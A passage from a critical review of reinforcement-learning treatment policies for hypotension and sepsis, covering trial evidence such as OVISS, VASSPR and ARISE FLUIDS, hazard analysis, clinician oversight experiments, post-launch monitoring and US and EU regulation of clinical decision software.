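$$s_1 = f_R(o_1, \dots, o_T), \qquad (s_{t+1}, r_t) = f_T(s_t, a_t)$$

Another part of the model predicts blood glucose from each hidden state. The policy was trained by planning in this model and by copying the doctors' recorded doses. The copying was meant to keep the policy's advice within a reasonable range.

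The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the hospitals where it was developed and 2.28 in outside data. The target range is 3.9 to 10.0, so a patient with a predicted level of 5.5 could easily have a dangerously low one. The policy's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units in the development hospitals and 1.20 in the outside data, which is more reassuring but can't show that the policy is better than the doctors.

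The researchers then tested the system in steps:

1. They compared its doses with those of 15 doctors for 40 past patients, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The system's average error was 1.18 units. Junior doctors were off by 1.46, intermediate ones by 1.27 and senior ones by 0.95.
2. They tested it on 45 past patients from another hospital. Experts who didn't know which plan was which preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.
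3. They installed it in a hospital's computer system and asked specialists to judge its advice at the bedside for 20 patients. The specialists found about 70% of its plans acceptable at first. In a second review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%, considerably more than the first time.
4. They used it to treat 16 patients for five days, with doctors free to reject its advice.

The researchers plausibly attribute the rise in adoption during the third step to doctors' growing trust. The rise is still hard to interpret, because trust can grow without the advice getting any better.

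In the final trial, doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24 hours, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time spent below the range hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%), and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

Because the trial had no control group, it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the software. The patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control, and most such patients improve over five days of hospital meals and regular dose changes. The absence of severe low glucose is also weak evidence of safety, because even if 17% of patients treated this way had such episodes, there would be a 5% chance of none among 16 patients. Doctors rejected about a tenth of the recommendations, so the results reflect the combined decisions of the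 doctors and the software.

Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and recommend a large randomised one. Their sequence of steps would suit a hypotension policy, but the trial's conditions were much easier than those of treating hypotension. The patients had no acute illness, and doctors had time to read each recommendation before the next meal, whereas a doctor treating a patient with a MAP of 50 may have a minute or two.

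### The other two human trials

The second trial tested advice on recovering from incontinence after prostate surgery. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected bladder diaries from 150 patients and used a model-free method to learn when to recommend more or less pelvic floor training. Sixteen other patients then used the system for three months. The median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and the median urine loss in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams.

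This trial had no control group either, and incontinence after this operation often improves within a year. The researchers describe the results as exploratory. The reward mostly measured whether patients completed their exercises and stayed engaged, so a high return doesn't necessarily mean fewer leaks. The paper is also inconsistent about its safeguards, because it rules out real-time exploration in patients but describes a method that occasionally picks an action other than the highest-scoring one. This inconsistency matters little when the action is 15 more minutes of exercise, but a team testing vasopressor doses would have to resolve it before treating the first patient.

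In the third trial, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a learned policy to control electrical brain stimulation in people with Parkinson's disease. Frost and colleagues list this study among the few whose data were already evenly spaced in time. Decisions in intensive care come at irregular times, so success with a stimulator would be weak evidence of how a vasopressor policy would perform.

### What OVISS found in the records

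The timing of vasopressin in septic shock offers the best opportunity to compare a learned policy with a randomised trial. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, using hourly data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The data covered up to 120 hours after the start of shock. Each hour, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. The researchers then applied it to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

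The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group with 33% mortality, that odds ratio would correspond to a fall to about 28.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the study compared hours when care matched the rule with hours when it didn't, not patients treated under two different policies.

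External validation on this scale is rare, and it makes a chance result unlikely. But very few patients were treated as the rule advised. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients. Of these, 2,362 received it, and only 338, or at most 4% of the 8,884, started it in the recommended hour.

The choice of reward may also favour vasopressin. Besides survival, blood pressure and lactate, the reward counted the norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score. Adding vasopressin usually allows staff to reduce norepinephrine, which can raise the reward even if the patient is no better off. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so this change can improve that part of the reward too. The results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave all parts of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead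 of 0.99, the odds ratio for death changed to 0.91, with an interval that included 1.

Local habits may also have shaped the rule. Doctors in the California hospitals who used vasopressin started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while those in the Pennsylvania hospitals, which supplied most of the external patients, waited until 0.6. The rule may therefore seem to start treatment unusually early in Pennsylvania partly because it reflects ordinary practice in California.

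Kalimouttou and colleagues made several checks for hidden confounding. They report an E-value of 1.46, calculated using the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. An unrecorded factor of that strength could explain the whole association, and one with a risk ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make it statistically insignificant. Both figures are modest, and the data did not include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons or other staff dealt with it, either of which could matter that much.

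The researchers also tested for an association that shouldn't exist, between care that matched the policy and death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. They count this as a pass because the interval includes 1, but the estimate is nearly as far from 1 as the main result, and the interval is too wide to rule out a bias of that size.

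In the other check, they assumed that starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient would not affect mortality, and found no significant association (odds ratio 1.10). This is an odd choice for such a test because the learned rule gives the drug to most patients, at a median of four hours. If early vasopressin saves lives, starting it at two hours might also help.

Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may reflect close attention from staff, which could itself improve survival. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

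### What VASSPR found in patients

A large randomised trial of early vasopressin reported its results in October 2026. It compared starting points close to those in OVISS, though it did not test the OVISS rule itself. According to PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, an entry in a database of trials run under everyday conditions, 13 American hospitals advised staff to add vasopressin when the combined dose of other vasopressors reached a set threshold. Each hospital alternated monthly between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, measured as norepinephrine. Doctors could depart from the advice.

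This design removes confounding by indication from the main comparison, because a patient's strategy depended on the hospital and the month, not on how sick the patient looked. The hospitals also switched strategies regularly, so each could be compared with itself.

HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reported that among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) adds that other outcomes did not improve either. Ithan Peltan, one of the trial's researchers, concluded that hospitals can be more conservative with vasopressin.

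| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Learned rule and actual practice | Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 |
| Median dose of other vasopressors when vasopressin started | 0.20 and 0.37 | 0.14 and 0.34 |
| Patients given vasopressin | 87% (recommended) and 31% (actual) | 68.0% and 42.7%, among those whose care was most likely to differ |
| Mortality | Odds ratio 0.81 when care matched the rule | 31.8% and 33.0% |

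The OVISS doses include only norepinephrine, while the VASSPR doses also include other drugs, but the two contrasts are similar. The VASSPR result is therefore relevant to the learned rule, although the trial did not test that rule.

By a rough calculation that assumes equal group sizes and ignores which hospital treated each patient, the trial could have missed a fall in mortality as large as 4.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the observed difference of 1.2 points runs from that fall to a rise of 1.7 points. The corresponding odds ratio is 0.95, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.08, which just excludes the 0.81 from OVISS. However, patients in the same hospital and month tend to be alike, so the proper interval may well be wider and could include 0.81.

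The two strategies also differed less in treatment than their thresholds suggest. Even among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, the lower threshold raised the share who received vasopressin by only 25 percentage points, and the difference across all patients was probably smaller. If the drug's whole effect came from patients who received it only under the lower threshold, the 1.2-point difference in mortality would correspond to a difference of nearly 5 points among them, with a wide interval from about 16 points lower to 7 points higher. But patients who would have received vasopressin under either strategy got it sooner under the lower threshold, so they should account for some of any benefit.

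Defenders of the learned rule could also argue that a fixed threshold can't pick out the patients who benefit. The rule in OVISS depended on the time since the start of shock, the SOFA score and lactate, as well as the norepinephrine dose. Fixed thresholds also did badly in the OVISS records. For example, starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 was associated with higher mortality than actual practice. But that threshold starts vasopressin much later than either threshold in VASSPR, and the comparison could be confounded in the same way as the rest of OVISS.

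The argument is weaker than it appears because the rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients. Most of its benefit would therefore have to come from using the drug earlier or more widely, which is roughly what the lower threshold in VASSPR tested. The rule could still save many lives if choosing the right hour for each patient matters a great deal, but neither study provides good evidence that timing matters this much.

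VASSPR therefore makes a large average benefit from early vasopressin unlikely, though a small one is still possible. It also makes confounding a more likely explanation for much of the OVISS association. The rule itself has not been tested, and hospitals have no good reason to adopt it outside a trial.

OVISS also found that patients whose care matched the rule had about half the odds of needing a machine to do their kidneys' work. In VASSPR, the median number of days without such treatment was 29 under both strategies. The two results are compatible. Fewer than one in six patients had this treatment in the California hospitals and in two of the three external data sets, and about one in five had it in the third. If VASSPR's patients were similar, the median patient never needed it, and halving the number who did would not change the median.

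### Less fluid and more vasopressor

The AI Clinician recommends little fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. None of the trials described here randomised patients to its advice, but recent trials have tested a shift in that general direction. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the ARISE FLUIDS trial, which randomised 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock at 51 sites. One group received little further fluid and an early vasopressor, while the other received more fluid first and a vasopressor later if needed.

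| | Early vasopressor | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in the first 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Received a vasopressor in that time | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died within 90 days | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 76.5% | 67.8% |

The risk of death within 90 days was 1.14 times as high with early vasopressors, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 1.54, so the trial can't show which approach is safer. The CLOVERS trial also found no benefit from restricting fluid.

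The AI Clinician's estimated value implied that mortality would fall by about half, from 16.4% to roughly 8%. A relative risk of 0.5 is far outside the ARISE FLUIDS interval, so a general move from fluid to vasopressors can't explain such a large gain, at least in patients like those in the trial. The gain would have to come from choosing the right dose for each patient, or from errors in the estimate.

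Peake and colleagues found no group of patients, by age, sex, lactate, severity, fluid already given or source of infection, in which one approach clearly did better. This is weak evidence against individual dosing, because the groups were small and a policy could combine these characteristics in ways the trial did not examine. The trial's patients had also been in the emergency department for only about two hours, while the AI Clinician learned from intensive care records. The trial excluded people who had already received more than two litres of fluid and some with conditions such as heart failure, who might gain most from a policy that limits fluid.

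The difference in pulmonary oedema supports caution with fluid, but staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, and Peake and colleagues accept that this may have influenced how often staff reported oedema. Any trial in which doctors see a policy's advice has the same problem. Where possible, such a trial should use outcomes that require little judgement, such as death, and any other outcomes should be assessed by people who don't know the patient's group.

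### Designing a trial of a hypotension policy

A policy that stays close to existing practice is safer to try, but its benefit is harder to detect. Suppose a policy changes treatment for every patient and lowers mortality from 33% to 29%. A trial would need about 2,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the policy changes treatment for only a quarter of patients and lowers their mortality by the same 4 points, overall mortality falls by 1 point, and the trial needs about 34,000 patients in each group. The difference shrinks further if doctors ignore some of the policy's advice.

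Hypotension policies are hard to test in trials because they often match usual care. Zhang and colleagues' policies differ from usual practice at only a limited number of decision points, and the policy in Adiyeke and colleagues' surgical study matched the doctors' vasopressor dose in 69% of intervals. A trial that included every hypotensive patient could therefore miss a worthwhile benefit, or a serious harm, in the few whose treatment changed.

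One solution is to include only patients for whom the policy and the doctor disagree. The doctor enters the planned treatment before seeing any advice. If the policy agrees, the patient gets that treatment and does not enter the trial. If it disagrees, the software randomly assigns the patient to have the policy's recommendations either shown to the doctor or hidden for the rest of the stay. The advice could then affect every patient in the trial, so the trial needs far fewer patients. Running the policy in silent mode beforehand can show how often such disagreements occur.

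Entering a plan takes time, so this design is unsuitable for a patient whose pressure is collapsing. Doctors may also learn from the advice and apply it to patients in the control group, which would make the two groups more alike. Switching whole hospitals between periods with and without the software, as VASSPR did with its thresholds, reduces that problem but needs more patients. A first randomised trial could compare time below 65 mmHg, vasopressor doses and harms such as abnormal heart rhythms, which takes fewer patients than comparing deaths. A good result would justify a larger trial, but it would not show that the policy saves lives.

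## Overseeing a system in clinical use

Even a policy that did well in a randomised trial can harm patients in everyday use. Sensors fail, hospitals change their drugs and protocols, and staff get used to the software and watch it less closely than they did during the trial. Before launch, a hospital needs a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could hurt a patient and gives a warning sign and a safeguard for each. After launch, someone has to watch for those signs and have the authority to switch the system off.

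### Five hazards of a hypotension adviser

Suppose the software reads blood pressure, laboratory results and infusion rates every hour and recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor to a doctor.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or late input | A vasopressor for a patient who doesn't need it, or none for one who does | The arterial line and the arm cuff disagree, or a value is old | Show the time of every input, and give no advice if an important one is out of date |
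| Unfamiliar patient | Fluid for a patient whose heart can't pump it | Few similar patients in the records, or models in an ensemble disagree | Give no advice, and tell the staff why |
| Abrupt dose change | A sudden fall or surge in pressure | Recommended doses swing from hour to hour | Limit the change in each step |
| Advice to withhold treatment | Organs run short of blood while staff wait | The software advises no treatment at a very low MAP | Block such advice below a set MAP, and keep the monitor's own alarms on |
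| Changed local protocol | A wrong dose or an outdated target | Staff suddenly start rejecting more advice | Return to silent mode and usual care until the team has retested the system |

Plausible but wrong readings are the hardest input errors to catch. An arterial line measures pressure through a column of fluid that leads to a sensor, which should be level with the heart. If staff raise the bed by 20 cm and leave the sensor where it was, the reading goes up by about 15 mmHg. A true MAP of 57 mmHg then appears as 72, and the software detects no hypotension. A check for impossible values would miss this error, but a comparison with a cuff reading would probably reveal it.

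Other information never reaches the record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which nobody can chart. Software that tries to account for these losses may recommend more fluid for a patient who is already visibly overloaded with it.

A patient can differ from those in the training data because doctors are treating a different problem. For example, when arteries in the brain go into spasm after a brain haemorrhage, doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal, an exception noted in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). A policy learned from sepsis patients might recommend a lower dose, which could cause a stroke. The hospital should exclude such patients by diagnosis, because their blood pressure and laboratory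 results may not distinguish them from the patients in the training data.

Giving no advice is also risky, because a busy doctor may take a blank screen to mean that no treatment is needed. "No advice for this patient" and "no treatment recommended" therefore have to look quite different.

Many policies choose a dose afresh at each step, and their reward doesn't penalize large changes, so the recommended dose can change abruptly. For a patient near the boundary between two states, a policy may recommend 0.30 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute in one hour and 0.05 in the next. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so a cut that large could make blood pressure collapse. Limiting the size of each change prevents this, but a limit on increases could delay treatment when a patient is deteriorating fast. In that situation, the software should leave the decision to the doctor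 instead of recommending a small increase. Limits also change the policy, so the team has to evaluate it again with the limits in place.

Changes to protocols or drug supplies can make the software's dose records or recommendations wrong, even when the changes seem unrelated to it. If the pharmacy doubles the concentration of norepinephrine in its infusion bags, software that calculates doses from the pump's rate and the old concentration will record half the true dose. If the hospital adopts a blood pressure target of 60 to 65 mmHg for older patients, a policy whose reward penalises any MAP below 65 will continue to recommend treatment at 62. The people who change protocols and drug supplies need to know that they must tell the team responsible for the software.

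Dose limits and minimum pressures should be simple rules outside the learned model, applied to the patient's actual measurements, so that an error in the model can't disable them. Returning to usual care requires staff who can still manage hypotension without the software, which they may find harder after years of using it.

### The safety case for the AI Clinician

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Festor and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's developers, worked through part of a safety case for that system. They followed AMLAS, a safety engineering method for turning each hazard into a requirement for the learned model and then gathering evidence that the model meets it.

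Expert clinicians helped define four dangerous decisions. The researchers counted how often these occurred at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. It is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, but it was the best available in the data.

| Dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made that decision |
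|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with MAP below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with MAP of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| More than 240 mL of fluid an hour, with MAP of 75 or more, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% |

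Clinicians made 21,489 of these decisions in total, or 2.2% of all decision points. The four rows add up to 22,489, so either some decisions count under two definitions or one of the figures is wrong. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. It did better than clinicians in three of the four situations, but the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. The significance test treated all decisions as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the evidence is weaker than the test result suggests.

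The researchers then used a model-free method to retrain the system with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision. The new policy recommended 18,929 dangerous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians made but only 6% fewer than the original system recommended.

One likely reason is that the AI Clinician gives the same advice to every patient in a clustered state, which can include patients on both sides of a threshold. A penalty also discourages a decision without ruling it out, so the algorithm can still choose it if the expected return is high enough. A separate rule that checked each patient's actual MAP could block all 18,929, although someone would still have to choose the right treatment.

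The researchers report that retraining improved safety without substantially reducing performance, based on estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. If survival still scored 100 and death −100, as in the original system, these values would imply that almost no patients would die under the original policy and that about half died under the clinicians. Actual mortality in the original study's data was 22.5%. Errors that large make it impossible to tell from these estimates how much the safety penalty reduced performance.

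It is also uncertain how many of the clinicians' decisions were mistakes. Clinicians left a MAP below 55 essentially untreated more than half of the time, and those patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate. They may have judged that these patients could tolerate the low pressure. Festor and colleagues accept that some patients were probably dying and that some decisions had good clinical reasons. They did not study what happened to patients after dangerous decisions, so the counts measure how often treatment broke a rule but not how often it caused harm.

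The four hazard definitions cover only doses that are too high or too low, not late data, abrupt changes or new protocols. The researchers suggest adding a hazard for giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. They left testing in a working hospital for later.

### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch the software's mistakes. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this with 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. The researchers then showed the doctor recommendations that they had written but presented as an AI system's, and let the doctor revise the doses. Finally,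 they asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Each doctor was shown six recommendations, two of them unsafe. One unsafe recommendation called for a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and leaking heart valves. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but this figure includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. On a real ward, asking would help only if a senior colleague were available in time and recognised the danger.

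Advice can affect treatment even when the doctor doesn't accept it in full. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier experiment with written cases, found that AI advice significantly changed the doses doctors chose. In the mock ward, doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because unsafe advice was further from what they had first chosen.

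Colleagues can also weaken a doctor's judgement. In half of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation but then agreed to let it go ahead.

The explanations did not clearly help. The screen showed four kinds, including the patient measurements that had most influenced the advice and the predicted change in mortality. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. There was no clear difference in how much they looked at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The doctors did not return to the chart or monitor more often after unsafe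 advice. They rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at the explanations. A hospital therefore shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until a test shows that they improve decisions.

Conditions in the mock ward made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be in practice. Doctors had no time limit, and the 19 in the eye-tracking study averaged 5.4 minutes per case. A third of the system's advice was dangerously wrong, and the researchers had told the doctors that nobody had tested the system prospectively.

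Unsafe advice should be much rarer in clinical use than in the experiment. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors respond as they did in the experiment. They would reject about 17 of the unsafe recommendations and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one rejection in 18 would prevent harm. Doctors who noticed this might reasonably start to trust the software more, and would then probably miss more of its mistakes.

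Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), distinguishes errors of commission, in which staff follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Hypotension is often urgent, and the FDA considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, when there is too little time to weigh other information.

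Clinicians may also be most open to advice that is hard to check. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians were sceptical about using AI for routine steps such as the first dose of fluid, but more receptive for complex decisions such as choosing a vasopressor. Only five clinicians took part, so this is weak evidence.

Even a careful doctor may share the software's mistake if both rely on the same wrong reading, such as a MAP of 72 from a badly placed sensor. A doctor's presence protects the patient only if the doctor has time to think, information the software lacks, and the authority to refuse its advice. When there is time, asking for the doctor's plan before showing the advice, as in the trial design described earlier, helps keep the doctor's judgement independent.

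### Monitoring after launch

Software can be widely used and still perform poorly. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed warning system that detected only 33% of sepsis cases in independent validation, where only 12% of its alerts were correct. Festor and colleagues also point to a trial of an alert for acute kidney injury that showed possible harm in some settings. Neither system chooses treatments, but both show why a hospital has to keep checking results with its own patients.

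Performance can also decline after a good start because of drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes a model less accurate. A hypotension team can detect drift early by continuing to compare the transition model's predicted MAP with actual MAP, as it did in silent mode. It should do this separately for each treatment and level of severity, since predictions can be accurate on average but poor at high vasopressor doses. A rise in missing inputs, blocked recommendations or cases in which the software gives no advice is another early sign.

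The team can't rely on deaths alone, because a rise in mortality would take too long to detect. If mortality rose from 30% to 33%, the hospital would need about 3,800 patients before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The team should therefore also track the faster measures suggested earlier for a first trial, such as time below 65 mmHg. It should decide before launch which results will trigger an investigation and which will return the software to silent mode.

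The log should record, for every recommendation, the inputs as the software received them, the model version, the advice shown on the screen, the treatment given and any reason for rejecting the advice. A sudden rise in rejections may point to a changed protocol or a broken data feed. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the advice may be good or staff may have stopped questioning it. To tell the difference, specialists can review a random sample of cases in which staff accepted the advice, without knowing what the software advised.

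### Retraining on records that the software has shaped

If the system is retrained on recent records to correct for drift, the behaviour policy in those records is partly the software's own, because staff have been following its recommendations. The software can therefore cause a shortage of data on treatments it does not recommend. Suppose clinicians used to give a treatment in 10% of the 400 recorded steps for some patient state, or 40 examples. If the software recommends something else and the share falls to 2%, the next 400 steps contain only eight. A rule that excludes actions with fewer than 20 examples would then prevent the retrained policy from recommending the treatment, even if it is the better option.

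Rejected advice can also make confounding worse. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 patients have a danger sign that doctors can see but the records omit. With either treatment A or B, 30% of these patients recover, compared with 70% of the others. The software recommends A for everyone.

| | Patients given B with the danger sign | Patients given B without it | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
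|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| After the software | 100 | 20 | 65% | 37% |

Before launch, B looks 7 or 8 percentage points worse than A because patients with the danger sign receive B twice as often as the others (50% compared with 25%). After launch, doctors accept A for most patients but still insist on B for many of those with the danger sign. B now looks almost 29 points worse, although neither treatment has changed. A policy learned from the new records would avoid B even more strongly.

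The log helps because it records which advice the doctor saw, but it can't supply the missing danger sign. Recording the doctor's plan before the advice appears is more useful, since it preserves some evidence of what staff would have done without the advice. With ethical approval, the hospital can also hide the advice for a randomly chosen share of patients. If doctors consider two treatments equally reasonable, a trial can assign patients to one or the other at random and provide unconfounded data on both. Each retrained version is a new policy, so it needs the same checks as the first, including a period in silent mode.

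### US rules

In the United States, the first legal issue is whether the software is a medical device. FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 is not binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets the law. Decision support for health professionals is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with medical information, such as individual test results or clinical guidelines.
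3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without giving a specific directive or replacing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't mainly rely on the software.

A hypotension adviser would probably fail several of these criteria. A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but FDA's examples of devices include software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings, which the agency considers a pattern. Hourly MAP readings would presumably count as a pattern too. Recommending one particular dose is a specific directive, which fails the third criterion. FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets all the other criteria.

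The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't satisfy it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency removed time pressure from its interpretation of the third criterion in January 2026, but Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in a presentation that March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that it still counts under the fourth. Showing a ranked list of doses instead of one would therefore not be enough to exempt the adviser. By contrast, FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that uses a patient's daily blood results to suggest several options for intravenous fluid, provided that it also meets the fourth criterion.

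The FDA is changing its guidance on the evidence such software needs. On 7 January 2026 it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

Retraining may also require a new application to FDA if it significantly changes the device. US law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan for a hypotension adviser might let the manufacturer refit the model on new records if the refitted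 model passes fixed tests for each level of severity. It could not cover turning the adviser into a system that controls a pump, because that would be a new intended use.

### Automatic dosing

A closed-loop controller adjusts an infusion pump without waiting for a doctor. It may use the same policy as an adviser, but its hazards are different. With the sensor 20 cm too low, an adviser would show a doctor a misleading recommendation, whereas a controller aiming for a MAP of 65 could turn down norepinephrine in a patient whose true pressure was already 57. When data are missing, an adviser can give no advice, but a controller needs a safe default, such as holding the last dose and sounding an alarm, because the patient may depend on the drug.

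To address these problems, the FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control recommends that developers plan for sensor faults, define a fallback mode and test whether staff can take over safely. Evidence from an advisory trial is not enough for a closed-loop system, because doctors in the trial may have rejected the worst recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* considers decision support appropriate at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before anyone uses such systems unsupervised.

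The same distinction appears in the FDA's August discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It is a consultation, not a rule, and wouldn't apply to an ordinary table of treatment probabilities. It could matter for systems like Wu and colleagues', in which a language model chooses the dose.

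### European rules and the DECIDE-AI guideline

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A vasopressor adviser could well belong in class III. Rule 22 explicitly puts closed-loop treatment systems there.

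The EU's AI Act adds duties for providers of high-risk AI. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent conformity assessment, as devices in these classes do. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias. If the system continues to learn after launch, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, which is the retraining problem described above.

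These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, so a hypotension adviser already has to meet that law's requirements.

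DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers small, early studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. It lists 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The items include how the system fitted into clinical work, how often users followed its advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the software during the study. A useful report on a hypotension adviser would also state how many times the software gave no advice, which recommendations safety rules blocked, and what happened to patients when doctors disagreed with its advice.
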